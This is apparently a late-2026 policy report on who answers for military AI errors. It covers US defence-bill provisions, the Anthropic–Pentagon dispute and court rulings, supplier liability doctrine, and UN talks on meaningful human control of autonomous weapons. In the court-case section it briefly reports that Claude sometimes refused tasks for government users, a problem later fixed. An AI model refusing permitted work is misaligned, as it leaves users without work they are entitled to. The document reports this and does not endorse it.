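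In June 2026 the House Armed Services Committee approved a more modest change in the annual defence bill. It would direct the Pentagon to revise Directive 3000.09 to cover mission planning as well as weapons. According to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Congress Wants Controls on How AI is Used for Targeting and Planning*, lawmakers were worried about AI that generates target lists or operational plans. Bryan Clark of the Hudson Institute, a think tank, told the magazine the provision would be a "big change".

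The size of the change would depend on how the Pentagon wrote the revision. If it treated target-list software like a semi-autonomous weapon, developers would have to test the software realistically and design it to allow human judgment, but the software would still be exempt from senior review. The people who ran the tests would be accountable for more, but the under secretaries would not have to approve anything new.

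The House text covers many of the same issues as the Senate Armed Services Committee's version but is less specific and defers more to the Pentagon, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*. The choice between them depends partly on whether Congress trusts the department to write its own limits. Technical details change too fast for Congress to keep up with, which favours the House approach, but the department could easily comply on paper with an instruction to "take into account" a risk.

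The House bill would also create a programme to report and analyse AI incidents and vulnerabilities across the department, from development to use in operations. This could matter at least as much as the wording on human judgment, because nobody can hold an official to an error rate that the department doesn't measure. The bill would also speed up the approval and deployment of AI models, according to MeriTalk's *House Armed Services Committee Advances $1.15T Defense Bill After Marathon Markup*, so the programme would have more systems to track.

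MeriTalk's *House Passes FY 2027 Defense Policy Bill, Sends NDAA to Senate* reported that Senate Democrats blocked debate on the Senate's version of the bill on 14 July over its cost and the military action against Iran, not over AI. The full House passed its version on 22 July. In October, the Center for American Progress's *Congress Should Put Commonsense Guardrails on Military Use of AI* was still urging lawmakers to include strong safeguards in the final text.

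By mid-November the two chambers had not agreed on one. Senator Tim Kaine expected them to settle it at the same time as the defence spending bill, according to Defense Daily's *Kaine*. Legal 500's *The 2026 Midterms And The National Security Outlook* (2026) gave a less confident forecast, because Democrats had won both chambers in the midterm elections and the outgoing Republican majorities had little time left. If Congress passes no defence bill before its term ends on 3 January 2027, the AI provisions will lapse and the new Congress will have to start again.

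## What suppliers answer for: the dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon

In February 2026, months before Congress took up limits on targeting software, the Pentagon supplier Anthropic refused to drop two limits from its terms of use. They barred the military from using its AI model, Claude, for fully autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. The Pentagon then excluded the company from defence work. The two sides argued mainly about who may decide how the military uses a model, and much less about who answers when the model's analysis is wrong.

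### Two limits and "any lawful use"

Judge Rita Lin's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026) reviews much of the correspondence in the dispute. American defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024, and in July 2025 Anthropic won a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. The military's version, Claude Gov, had looser terms than the commercial one. They allowed the analysis of foreign intelligence and offensive cyber operations, but prohibited lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans.

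In autumn 2025 the Pentagon told Anthropic to drop every restriction and accept "all lawful uses". Hegseth's January 2026 memorandum then required such terms in the department's AI contracts within 180 days, according to ASIS International, an association of security professionals. Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept those two.

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, gave his reasons the day before the Pentagon's deadline, in *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War* (the administration's name for the Defense Department) (Amodei, 2026). He argued that today's most advanced models are not reliable enough to select and attack targets by themselves, but accepted that fully autonomous weapons might one day prove critical to national defence. He objected to surveillance partly because of gaps in the law. Agencies can buy records of Americans'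 movements and web browsing without a warrant, and AI can combine them into a detailed picture of anyone's life.

Amodei's argument about weapons concerns how much error is tolerable, but his statement gives no error rate that a reader could check. The limit also wouldn't cover a tool like the depot software, because Amodei objected to weapons that take people out of the loop entirely. He listed intelligence analysis and operational planning among Claude's existing military uses. An officer who approved a Claude-written target file after 20 seconds would apparently have stayed within Anthropic's terms.

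Pentagon spokesman Sean Parnell said the military had no interest in mass surveillance of Americans, which he called illegal, or in autonomous weapons that operate without human involvement, DW reported. By his account, the Pentagon was demanding permission for things it didn't want to do. But ASIS International noted that the department could change its policies. In June, the president ordered it to revise Directive 3000.09.

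### The blacklist and the courts

Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February and gave him until 5 p.m. on the 27th to accept. Otherwise, Hegseth said, he would declare Anthropic a "supply chain risk" or might invoke the Defense Production Act, which lets the government compel a company to supply it. Amodei pointed out that the first threat implied Claude was a danger to national security, while the second implied it was essential to national security.

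On 27 February President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology. Hegseth told military contractors to stop doing any business with the company, and on 3 March he formally designated it a supply chain risk under two statutes. The Pentagon's chief information officer ordered the removal of Anthropic's products within 180 days, according to the National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban*.

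A four-page memo by Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering, supplied the reasoning for the designation that Lin reviewed. Pentagon rules assign this kind of risk assessment to the under secretary for intelligence. Michael was also negotiating the contract, and the day after Hegseth signed the designation, he emailed Amodei that they were "very close" to a deal. In the memo, he wrote that Anthropic could disable or alter Claude during an operation. Anthropic produced evidence that it can't access, change or shut down a model once the military has deployed it, and the government did not rebut this. Government lawyers then argued that the company might tamper with a future version.

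Anthropic challenged the two designations in different courts and got opposite results.

| | California district court, 27 August | D.C. Circuit, 25 September |
|---|---|---|
| Who can pose the risk | "An adversary" | "Any person" |
| Bad motive needed? | Yes | No |
| Free speech | Government punished Anthropic for public criticism | Government acted because Anthropic refused a contract term |
| Result | Designation set aside | Designation upheld, 2–1 |

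The appeals court's opinion in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (D.C. Circuit, 2026) relied on the fact that Anthropic trains restrictions into Claude, which had sometimes refused tasks for government users. It also cited a dispute over whether the company's terms allowed the use of Claude in an overseas operation. Lin gave both points much less weight. The refusals she discussed came from the commercial version, used by a public health agency, and Anthropic had worked with the agency to fix the problem. As for the overseas operation, an Anthropic executive had questioned a use of Claude in a remark to another vendor, and Amodei had told the Pentagon before the blacklisting that the company had no objection.

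The D.C. Circuit asked only whether Hegseth's determination was reasonable, and resolved ambiguities in the government's favour because national security was at stake, according to Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026). In her dissent, Judge Karen Henderson wrote that a contractor must now agree to the secretary's demands or risk being labelled a national security threat. MeriTalk's *DC Circuit Upholds Pentagon’s Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Designation* quotes her as saying that Congress meant the law for threats such as sabotage by foreign adversaries.

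Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit on 13 October to rehear the case, and the government opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). The court had not decided by 20 November, when *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?* (Morse, 2026) predicted that it would probably agree to the rehearing. Judging by these latest reports, Anthropic entered December 2026 still excluded from Pentagon systems and contract work, while Lin's injunction blocked the wider federal ban. Other suppliers have taken its place, and by 1 May the Pentagon had agreed to use AI from xAI, Google and six other companies in classified systems (Harris and Cho, *US Federal Government And Anthropic*).

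### Who decides and who answers

In April the D.C. Circuit had refused to suspend the exclusion while the case was pending. Todd Blanche, the acting attorney general, responded that military authority and operational control belong to the president and the department, "not a tech company", MeriTalk reported. This argument is about democracy as well as command, because voters can remove a president, Congress can cut off money, and a military court can try an officer, but none of them can dismiss the head of Anthropic. Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, a statement from a think tank close to the administration, accepts that a company may criticise the government and decline its business. He objects to a supplier that stays in a critical system while reserving control over lawful uses.

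Michael said, for example, that Anthropic's leaders told him at a meeting in December 2025 that the Pentagon would have to call the company in real time to get an exception to one of its limits. If that is accurate, an officer under attack might have to wait for a company executive to answer the phone, and no commander could discipline the executive for a bad answer. In *A statement from Dario Amodei*, published in March, Amodei denied wanting any part in operational decisions and said that his two limits covered broad areas of use.

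Anthropic's best argument was that it knew how the model fails. In a January email to Michael, Amodei wrote that the limits came from the company's understanding of Claude's "capabilities, edge cases, and failure modes", not from doubts about the military's expertise. He also repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon switch to another supplier. A supplier that thinks its product is unsafe for a particular use may refuse to sell it for that use without taking control of the customer's operations.

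The Pentagon has the better argument about decisions during an operation, and Anthropic about what a company may refuse to sell beforehand. But a model can perform a lawful use badly, and neither Directive 3000.09 nor Directive 505 sets a maximum error rate. A department that insists on deciding every lawful use for itself also takes on the duty to find out whether the model is good enough for each one. An elected government can fairly claim that power only if its officials answer for the results.

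Alan Rozenshtein, a law professor quoted by ASIS International, thinks Anthropic would have been far more comfortable selling to the military if Congress had set rules on autonomous weapons and surveillance. Legislation would also answer the democratic objection, because elected representatives would have set the limits instead of a company.

### What a contract promises

An AI contract has to divide responsibility for the input data, the model's performance and the use of its output. For Claude Gov, the California court found that Anthropic trained each model, while the Pentagon and cloud providers tested it before approving it for use. Anthropic did not run or supervise those tests and couldn't see what users typed. The Pentagon supplied the material for analysis and decided what to do with the answers.

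If an old military database lists a food warehouse as a depot and the model repeats the mistake, the error came from the customer's data. If the records are right and the model misreads them, the model performed badly, and the supplier's responsibility depends on what it promised. If the model flags the building as doubtful and an officer orders it bombed anyway, the fault lies in how the model was used. Investigators would need the input, the model version and the output to tell these cases apart, and the supplier might have only the model.

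A supplier that breaks its promise may still owe little. Under the federal government's standard terms for commercial products, the seller promises that an item is fit for the purpose described in the contract. But unless the seller gave an express warranty that goes further, it doesn't have to pay for consequential damage from defects in items the government has accepted. It might have to repair or replace the faulty depot software, but not pay for the warehouse.

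The people who use the software may expect much more than this. Anthropic's terms bound the companies that supplied Claude to the Pentagon on their own platforms, so an analyst might never have read those terms. Claude also held high-level government approvals for cloud security, which concern the protection of information, but an analyst could easily take them as evidence that Claude's answers are reliable. The West Point cadets likewise gave more weight to an adviser described as extensively tested.

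Suppliers can add to the confusion by describing the same system in different ways. In his February statement, Amodei described Claude as extensively deployed for "mission-critical applications", while Anthropic warned in its usage policy of applications for which the model was not ready. Both could be true, but an analyst needs to know which description fits the task at hand. A short notice beside each output, giving the tested uses, the measured error rate and the test conditions, would help that analyst more than a clause in a contract between two companies.

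### Supplier staff inside headquarters

Some suppliers put their own cleared engineers inside military headquarters. OpenAI, which announced a Pentagon deal within hours of Trump's order against Anthropic, said its cleared staff would be in the loop. This doesn't appear to mean the staff approve individual outputs.

A cleared engineer could be the best-placed person in the building to catch an error, since the engineer can see the secret data and understands the software. But the engineer is not in the chain of command. The employer sets the engineer's duties under the contract, and an officer who wants them changed generally has to go through the official who manages the contract. US military law can apply to civilians who accompany forces in the field during a war or similar operation, but it would rarely apply to an engineer at a headquarters in Virginia.

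The engineer can still change who gets attacked. In an invented example, the depot software lists 200 buildings, 20 of them wrongly labelled. The commander complains that the list is too short, so the engineer lowers the score a building needs, and the list grows to 500, with 150 wrongly labelled. The contract may call this technical support, but it raised the share of wrong labels from 10 to 30 per cent. The commander may not have known that asking for more targets would have this effect, and the engineer, who did know, had no authority to accept it.

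Such an engineer is partly in the accountable chain in practice, though not formally. The headquarters could fix much of this problem by requiring an officer to approve every change to the settings, after the engineer has stated in writing how many more errors to expect from it. The engineer would answer for the estimate and the officer for accepting it.

A supplier can't always blame the military for what its own employees do. CACI, the contractor whose executive wanted humans to make the decisions about AI, supplied interrogators to Abu Ghraib prison in Iraq in 2003 and 2004. Three Iraqi former detainees sued the company in 2008. CACI argued that the Army had controlled the interrogators, but in November 2024 a federal jury ordered it to pay the men $42 million. CACI denied wrongdoing and appealed. The verdict took 16 years even though the case concerned deliberate mistreatment, which is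 much easier to condemn than a wrong label.

### Boyle and Koohi

Victims who sue a supplier over defective equipment face two further obstacles in American courts. One comes from a lawsuit over the death of David Boyle, a Marine helicopter co-pilot who survived a crash into the sea off Virginia in 1983 but drowned inside the aircraft. His father sued the manufacturer, arguing that the escape hatch was defective because it opened outwards, against the pressure of the water.

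In *Boyle v. United Technologies* (1988), the Supreme Court ruled by five votes to four that a military supplier doesn't have to pay for a design defect under state law if three conditions are met. The government must have approved reasonably precise specifications, the equipment must have matched them, and the supplier must have warned the government of any dangers that it knew about and the government didn't. The majority reasoned that the government should decide how to trade off safety against combat performance in military designs, and that suppliers would pass the cost of lawsuits on to the government through higher prices.

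This government contractor defence fits a commercial AI model badly. The court gave the example of an official who orders stock helicopters by model number and so has no real interest in how the hatch opens. Similarly, when the Pentagon buys a general-purpose model, it has chosen few details of the design unless it specified the training or the acceptable errors. The condition about warnings is easier to apply. Anthropic told the Pentagon that Claude was not reliable enough for fully autonomous weapons. That warning would probably help the company if the Pentagon used Claude in such a weapon anyway. But the condition covers only dangers a supplier knows about, so it could reward a company for not testing.

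The other obstacle is broader and comes from litigation over the downing of Iran Air 655. Relatives of some of the victims sued the United States and companies that had helped build the Aegis system. In *Koohi v. United States* (1992), the federal appeals court for the western states rejected both sets of claims. Congress allows many negligence suits against the government but excludes those that arise from combat in time of war, and the court held that the fighting in the Gulf counted as war even though it was undeclared. It also reasoned that suits against the manufacturers would impose the same duty of care that Congress had excluded.

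Under *Koohi*, a supplier doesn't have to show that the government approved its design or that the supplier gave any warning. The court never decided whether Aegis was defective, although its displays had made the crew's mistake easier to make. Families of people killed in an American strike on a wrongly labelled building would probably face the same obstacle, even if they could prove that software contributed to the strike. The ruling doesn't bind courts in other parts of the country or stop the government from enforcing its own contract.

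### Should suppliers pay for wrong analysis?

Liability would give suppliers a reason to find errors before anyone acts on them. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that $3 million of extra testing would prevent ten wrongful strikes a year. A supplier that had to pay $1 million for each strike would save $7 million by doing the tests. A supplier that paid nothing would have no financial reason to do them unless its customer insisted. Liability could raise prices, as the Supreme Court feared, but a supplier with fewer errors would have lower costs and could charge less than its rivals. Lawsuits can also force a company to hand over its test results, which an injured family has almost no other way to see.

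The main argument against making suppliers liable is that they don't control how the military uses their models. A company that can't see the prompts, the target file or the officer's decision can't tell whether anyone is misusing its model. The military also chooses how much error to accept in each operation. If suppliers could be sued, juries would have to judge combat decisions with much of the evidence classified. Some good suppliers might leave the market, and soldiers would have to use worse tools.

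A supplier that expected to be held liable for wrong analysis would also want control over how its model is used, including the power to forbid risky applications, watch for misuse and switch the model off. This is close to what the Pentagon feared from Anthropic. The government can't reasonably demand unrestricted use and also expect the supplier to answer for uses the supplier warned against. But a supplier that sets limits on use has less excuse for failures within those limits.

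Holding suppliers liable for what they knew and concealed would avoid most of these problems. If tests showed that the depot software confused warehouses with depots and the company hid the results, the company should pay, because disclosing them was within its control. If it disclosed them and a commander used the software anyway, the government should pay. The False Claims Act already lets the government recover three times its losses from a supplier that knowingly makes false claims to get paid, and a whistleblower can start the case. That money compensates the government and rewards the whistleblower, so the owner of the bombed warehouse would get none of it.

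The Pentagon has other ways to punish a supplier. Anthropic told the California court that the blacklisting could reduce its 2026 revenue by several billion dollars. The government based its case on Anthropic's terms, its public statements and tasks Claude might refuse, not on any false analysis by Claude.

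## How the United Nations debate on autonomous weapons compares

A military that decides for itself how to use a supplier's model must also decide how well its people need to understand it. Diplomats in Geneva have debated this since 2014, but only for weapons. Many favour meaningful human control, the standard that Army lawyer Jason DiNapoli wants for the Pentagon's AI.

### What "meaningful" adds

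Article 36, a British campaign group that works on weapons law, proposed the standard of meaningful human control over each attack in 2013, with three requirements. The operator and the planners need adequate information about the target area, the weapon's effects and why a particular object was suggested as a target. A person must take a positive action to start the attack. The people who assess the information and carry out the attack must be accountable for the outcome.

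The word "meaningful" was meant to exclude token control. Article 36 later explained that someone who presses a fire button because a computer indicates they should, without understanding the situation, has no real control. An officer who approved a Lavender name in 20 seconds would fail that test even though he was in the loop. An analyst using the depot software would also fail if they did not know why it had picked that building.

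### Sparrow's argument

One of the main philosophical arguments behind the campaign is older. In a 2007 article called "Killer Robots", the Australian philosopher Robert Sparrow argued that autonomous weapons create a responsibility gap. In outline:

1. It is wrong to fight a war in which nobody can fairly bear responsibility for the deaths.
2. A person can fairly bear responsibility for a death only with enough control over the decision that caused it.
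3. The programmers of a truly autonomous weapon lack that control. The weapon may learn and choose targets they could not predict, and they may have warned the buyer about this.
4. The commander also lacks it, because the orders do not determine which target the weapon picks.
5. The weapon can't bear responsibility, since nobody can punish a thing that can't suffer.
6. There is no better candidate, so it is wrong to use such weapons.

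Sparrow compared autonomous weapons to child soldiers, who make choices that their commander doesn't control but are too young to bear full responsibility for them.

Most critics dispute the fourth step, arguing that a commander who deploys a weapon knowing that it sometimes errs has accepted that risk and can answer for it, much as an artillery officer answers for shells that land off target. Sparrow anticipated this reply and thought that holding the commander responsible became less fair the more the weapon decided for itself.

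The reply works best when someone has measured the risk. Suppose tests show that a weapon attacks the wrong object in 2 per cent of launches. A commander who launches 50 should expect one wrong attack and can fairly answer for it. If smoke raises the rate to 10 per cent, about five attacks will be wrong, but the commander knowingly accepted only one. Responsibility for the other four depends on whether the commander or the testers could have foreseen the effect of smoke.

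A commander may accept a small risk for good reasons and do nothing wrong, yet still owe a bereaved family an explanation. The philosophers Thomas Simpson and Vincent Müller argued in 2016 that the crucial question is whether a weapon distributes risk fairly, which makes its design a matter for public regulation. On their view, the people who set the acceptable error rate matter more than the last person to operate the weapon.

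Sparrow was writing about weapons that choose their own targets. Having an analyst approve each target closes the gap in responsibility only if the analyst has a way to find out that a label is false. Otherwise Sparrow's argument applies with little change, because the developers didn't choose the building, the commander relied on the file, and the analyst had a veto but no evidence that would justify using it.

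### Tracking and tracing

In 2018 the philosophers Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven tried to define what makes control meaningful. They adapted a theory of free will in which people are responsible for an action if the process that led to it was their own and responded to reasons. Their account has two conditions, neither of which requires a person to operate the controls directly.

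The tracking condition is that the system responds to the relevant moral reasons of the people who design and use it, and to the facts that bear on those reasons. An army may bomb ammunition but not civilians' food, so if a depot held their flour instead of ammunition, the decision should change from attacking to not attacking. The "system" includes the people as well as the software. The software may respond only to trucks and the shape of the roof, which would look the same in both cases. An analyst who asks for a new image and sees the sacks can still make the system respond to the difference, but one who approves the label after 20 seconds probably can't.

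Tracing requires that at least one person involved in designing or using the system understands, or is in a position to understand, what it can do and what effects it may have. The same person must also be able to see that others may rightly hold them responsible for those effects. In the depot case, an engineer may know that the software confuses warehouses with depots but regard the strikes as the army's business. The analyst may know that she will have to answer for her approval but have never seen the test results. Neither would then meet both requirements, so the condition would fail. The headquarters could fix this by giving the analyst the test results and time to act on them.

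A target approval can meet one condition without the other. It might satisfy tracking but not tracing if the software is very accurate but nobody at headquarters knows its error rate. If the software is bad and the officer has read every test report on it, the approval satisfies tracing and the officer could fairly take the blame, but that doesn't protect the people in the mislabelled buildings.

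A clearance helps mainly with tracking, because it lets the analyst open the sources and discover the flour. It does little for tracing unless someone also explains how the software fails.

The account is weakest on whose reasons count. If Israeli commanders accepted 15 civilian deaths for each junior militant, as officers reported, software that kept every strike just within that limit would respond perfectly to its users' reasons. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven can exclude this case because they require a system to respond to the relevant moral reasons, but someone has to decide which reasons are relevant. An army would most obviously look to the law of war, which does not specify how many civilian deaths are excessive.

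### The text that the experts adopted

The talks take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty with 128 parties. The parties decide by consensus, so a single government can block a decision, as Khaama Press' *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement* explains. According to Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems*, the parties agreed in 2013 to hold informal expert meetings, which took place from 2014 to 2016. A formal group of governmental experts followed. In 2023 the parties told it to draft "a set of elements of an instrument" without deciding in advance whether the instrument would be binding.

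The GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (December 2025) covered weapons that identify, select and engage a target without an operator's intervention. The depot software and Lavender don't engage targets, so they fall outside it. The draft called for "context-appropriate human judgement and control". Under the draft, states should limit the types of target, the area, the duration and the number of attacks that a weapon can carry out by itself. They should also make sure people can deactivate it in time and that it can't significantly change its own mission.

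The draft's clauses on accountability went further than the Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons. Under the draft, states "must ensure individual accountability" and have effective ways to investigate possible violations of the law of war. They should also provide understandable screens, instructions and training. But the draft didn't specify which individual must be accountable, so a state could comply by naming the operator.

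In its *Statement on Box V* (2026), the campaign coalition Stop Killer Robots welcomed the provisions on screens and training because they help users understand a system. It told the group that meaningful accountability is possible only with meaningful human control. This claim is persuasive for individuals but too strong for states, which can owe reparation for a strike that no individual controlled.

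On 3 September 2026 the group's chair, the Dutch ambassador Robert in den Bosch, circulated a revised version. The United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026), an automatic transcript of that day's meeting, records him explaining a change to a paragraph on understanding the weapons. He said that "an understanding is difficult to ensure", so the new wording required only that people can understand the weapons. A clear manual might satisfy that requirement even if the operator had not read it. He also reduced another paragraph, apparently one on accountability, to its essentials so that it wouldn't interfere in states' internal matters.

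The group adopted its report overnight on 4–5 September after further cuts. Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) reports that Russia, the United States and others insisted on changes to widely supported provisions. The final version no longer refers to design and development, to ethics, or to predictability, reliability, explainability and traceability. The loss of traceability may matter most for accountability, because investigators need records to connect a wrong attack with the people whose decisions led to it.

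The report kept a requirement for human judgment and some form of control. In den Bosch and the Turkish delegate both spoke of "control and human judgment", which avoids the phrase "human control". That may have been a concession to the United States, which had rejected the phrase in March. According to a United Nations transcript, Türkiye said for the record that the wording creates no new legal standard and does not require constant direct control.

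In den Bosch also explained that the definition depends on what a weapon can do, whatever its designers intended. It therefore seems to cover a weapon that can choose its own targets, even if its users currently require an operator to choose them. American rules treat such a weapon as semi-autonomous.

Another of his explanations leaves a gap. A weapon apparently falls outside the definition if it attacks a specific group of targets that the people planning the attack "have themselves determined", such as a particular formation. The text wouldn't cover a weapon sent to destroy four tanks that a commander's staff have identified, but it would cover one that may attack any tank it finds in a valley. However, software may have proposed the four tanks and an officer may have approved them in 20 seconds, in which case the weapon might be exempt even though people had hardly chosen its targets.

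### Which weapons and which targets

The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which promotes the law of war, supported the July draft but wanted two additions. Its *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) proposed a ban on autonomous weapons that target people. The ICRC finds it hard to imagine realistic combat in which such a weapon could be used without a serious risk of unlawful attacks on civilians or on soldiers who are wounded or surrendering.

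The proposal would also restrict autonomous weapons to attacking objects that are military by nature, such as tanks and warships. This would exclude civilian buses and most warehouses, because their use can change. A bus that carried soldiers in the morning may carry only civilians by the afternoon, and a warehouse that held ammunition last month may hold food today. The restriction would prevent some errors without relying on anyone to notice them. It would also rule out some lawful attacks, which helps explain why the proposal met resistance.

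### What the November conference decided

The parties considered the report at a review conference that ended early on 21 November 2026. Seven countries, including Brazil and Austria, proposed starting negotiations on binding rules. Khaama Press, citing Reuters, reports that around 100 countries supported binding rules, while the United States, Russia and Israel opposed the approach.

The conference gave the experts two more years. Some delegations objected to "negotiate", and the parties settled on "develop", according to Yeni Şafak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact*, which relays a Swiss broadcaster. The Associated Press reports the verb as "elaborate" in the Los Angeles Times' *Nations agree to extend U.N. talks on AI killer robots* (2026). Either way, the parties have not promised a treaty. The experts may recommend a binding protocol, according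 to Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026), but any government can then reject it.

Opponents of a treaty can veto it, but they also make a case against it. At a preparatory meeting in September, recorded in the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, Russia said that existing law already applies fully and that states should choose their own methods of human control. It also expects autonomous weapons to reduce some of the harm of war. Russia is right that existing law applies, since an unlawful attack is unlawful whatever weapon carries it out. But if every state chooses its own method of control, investigators have no common standard for judging whether an operator knew enough.

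China asked for a mandate acceptable to everyone. It had publicly supported a ban in 2018, but *Meaningful Human Command* (Hepworth, Assaad and colleagues, 2026) calls its criteria so narrow as to be technologically and logically implausible. Austria argued that more discussion without a mandate to negotiate would settle nothing. Britain prefers to keep the subject within the convention, but it did not join France, Germany and 40 other states when they declared an earlier draft ready for negotiation, according to Article 36's *UK stays mute as France, Germany and 40 more states agree*.

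Supporters of a treaty could take the matter to a forum where no state has a veto. In October a committee of the UN General Assembly approved a resolution in which, according to the ICRC, 163 states called for negotiations. Governments agreed a ban on landmines outside the convention in 1997, but the United States, Russia and China never joined it. A treaty on autonomous weapons without those three would leave out many of the armed forces most likely to use them.

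A binding text could still help hold individuals accountable. The convention's 1996 protocol on mines obliges its members to punish people who wilfully kill or seriously injure civilians in breach of it. A similar clause would give prosecutors a clearer basis for a case against someone who ignored the limits on an autonomous weapon. It would do little about an honest mistake like the one at Kunduz, because it would cover only wilful acts.

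### Judgment, oversight, control and command

American diplomats have objected to the word "control". *Human Responsibility Retained*, from the Lieber Institute, a research centre at West Point, reports that in March 2026 they proposed "good faith human judgement and care" instead. They argued that existing law does not require human control and that such a standard could restrict legitimate weapons. The argument has some merit, since nobody controls an ordinary shell after firing it. But an officer who sincerely believes a false label has acted in good faith, so the proposed wording would protect against such an error only if "care" required a check that could expose it.

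Britain supported "context-appropriate human judgement and control" in Geneva, according to Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 13, No. 3*, but has also used the looser phrase "appropriate human oversight", which allows a human on the loop. British policy since 2022 also permits control through limits set in advance. Its advantage over the Geneva text is that its principles apply to AI throughout defence. They require the relevant people to have an appropriate understanding of a system and its outputs, including those of the depot software. But ministers can change this because it is government policy.

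Australia also supported the Geneva wording. In 2019 it had described to the expert group a "system of control" with many steps, from design and legal review to training and mission orders. This system usefully includes people who have time to think. But with so many steps, it can become unclear who is responsible, unless each step has a named person who accepts the risk left by the previous one.

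Hepworth and colleagues, most of them at Australian universities, propose replacing meaningful human control with "meaningful human command". They think the older idea assumes that machines have little autonomy and that people micromanage them. Their model is mission command, in which a leader explains the purpose of an operation, sets the acceptable risk and lets subordinates decide how to carry it out. Australian doctrine gives commanders responsibility, authority and accountability, so under this model the unit's commander would remain accountable.

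Unlike most of the other formulas, the proposal ties the person who answers for an operation to the person who sets its error tolerance. But mission command depends on subordinates who understand the purpose of their orders. A lieutenant who is sent to cut off the enemy's ammunition and finds a warehouse full of flour knows that destroying it would not serve that purpose. Software trained to recognise depots from above may be unable to draw that conclusion. Hepworth and colleagues acknowledge that several principles of mission command apply to machines only in some contexts.

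The approaches compare as follows with reliance on cleared personnel:

| Approach | Object of control | Who must understand the system | When people exercise control | Who answers | Does it cover decision support? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Article 36's meaningful human control | Each attack | Operators and planners | Before and at the start of an attack | Those who assess the information and attack | Partly, if it suggests targets |
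| Tracking and tracing | People and software together | At least one person who also knows that he or she is answerable | From design to use | That person | Yes |
| UN experts' text | Autonomous weapons and their effects | No particular person, but people must be able to understand the effects | Mainly in use | States and individuals | No |
| US human judgment | Use of force | Trained operators | Before or during an attack | Commanders and those who authorise or operate the weapon | Mostly no |
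| UK human oversight | AI systems in defence | "Relevant individuals" | Throughout a system's life | People whom the military identifies for each system | Yes |
| Australia's system of control | Weapons and operations | People at each step | From design to use | The chain of command | Not directly |
| Meaningful human command | The mission's purpose, limits and risk | The commander and staff | Mainly before the mission | The commander | Possibly, within command systems |
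| Cleared personnel | Secrets and the finished analysis | Users, as far as appropriate use requires | After the software's output | Intelligence staff | Yes |

An army could rely on cleared personnel and also adopt limits like those in the Geneva text. For instance, it could let cleared analysts use the software only in regions where engineers have tested it, and cap the number of labels per day at what the analysts can check.

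### The June exchanges on other military AI

The United Nations has begun to discuss software like this separately. In June 2026 governments, companies, researchers and campaigners met in Geneva for informal exchanges on AI in the military domain, which a General Assembly resolution had called for. The exchanges covered much more than the weapons talks, including decision support, but because they were informal they couldn't impose rules on anyone.

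In its briefing for the meeting, Human Rights Watch called for an immediate moratorium on using any AI system as the basis for targeting decisions. It argued that states should lift the moratorium only after making sure that people deliberate over each use of force and that the speed and scale of the work stay within what those people can mentally handle. It also wanted all such systems to be predictable, reliable, explainable and traceable, four qualities that the weapons experts deleted from their text three months later.

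A moratorium has little chance of being adopted while the United States credits AI with much of the pace of its strikes on Iran. It could also do harm if analysts made more mistakes without the software. The limit on speed and scale is more practical, because a headquarters can count the targets its staff approve and the minutes they spend on each.

Human Rights Watch also criticised the declarations on "responsible" military AI that governments have signed at a series of summits, warning that such abstract language could obscure duties states already have. Promising responsible use commits a government to less than agreeing to tell a family whether software helped select their house as a target and to give them a way to claim compensation. The briefing asked states for accessible remedies of this kind, but the weapons experts' new mandate covers only autonomous weapons.
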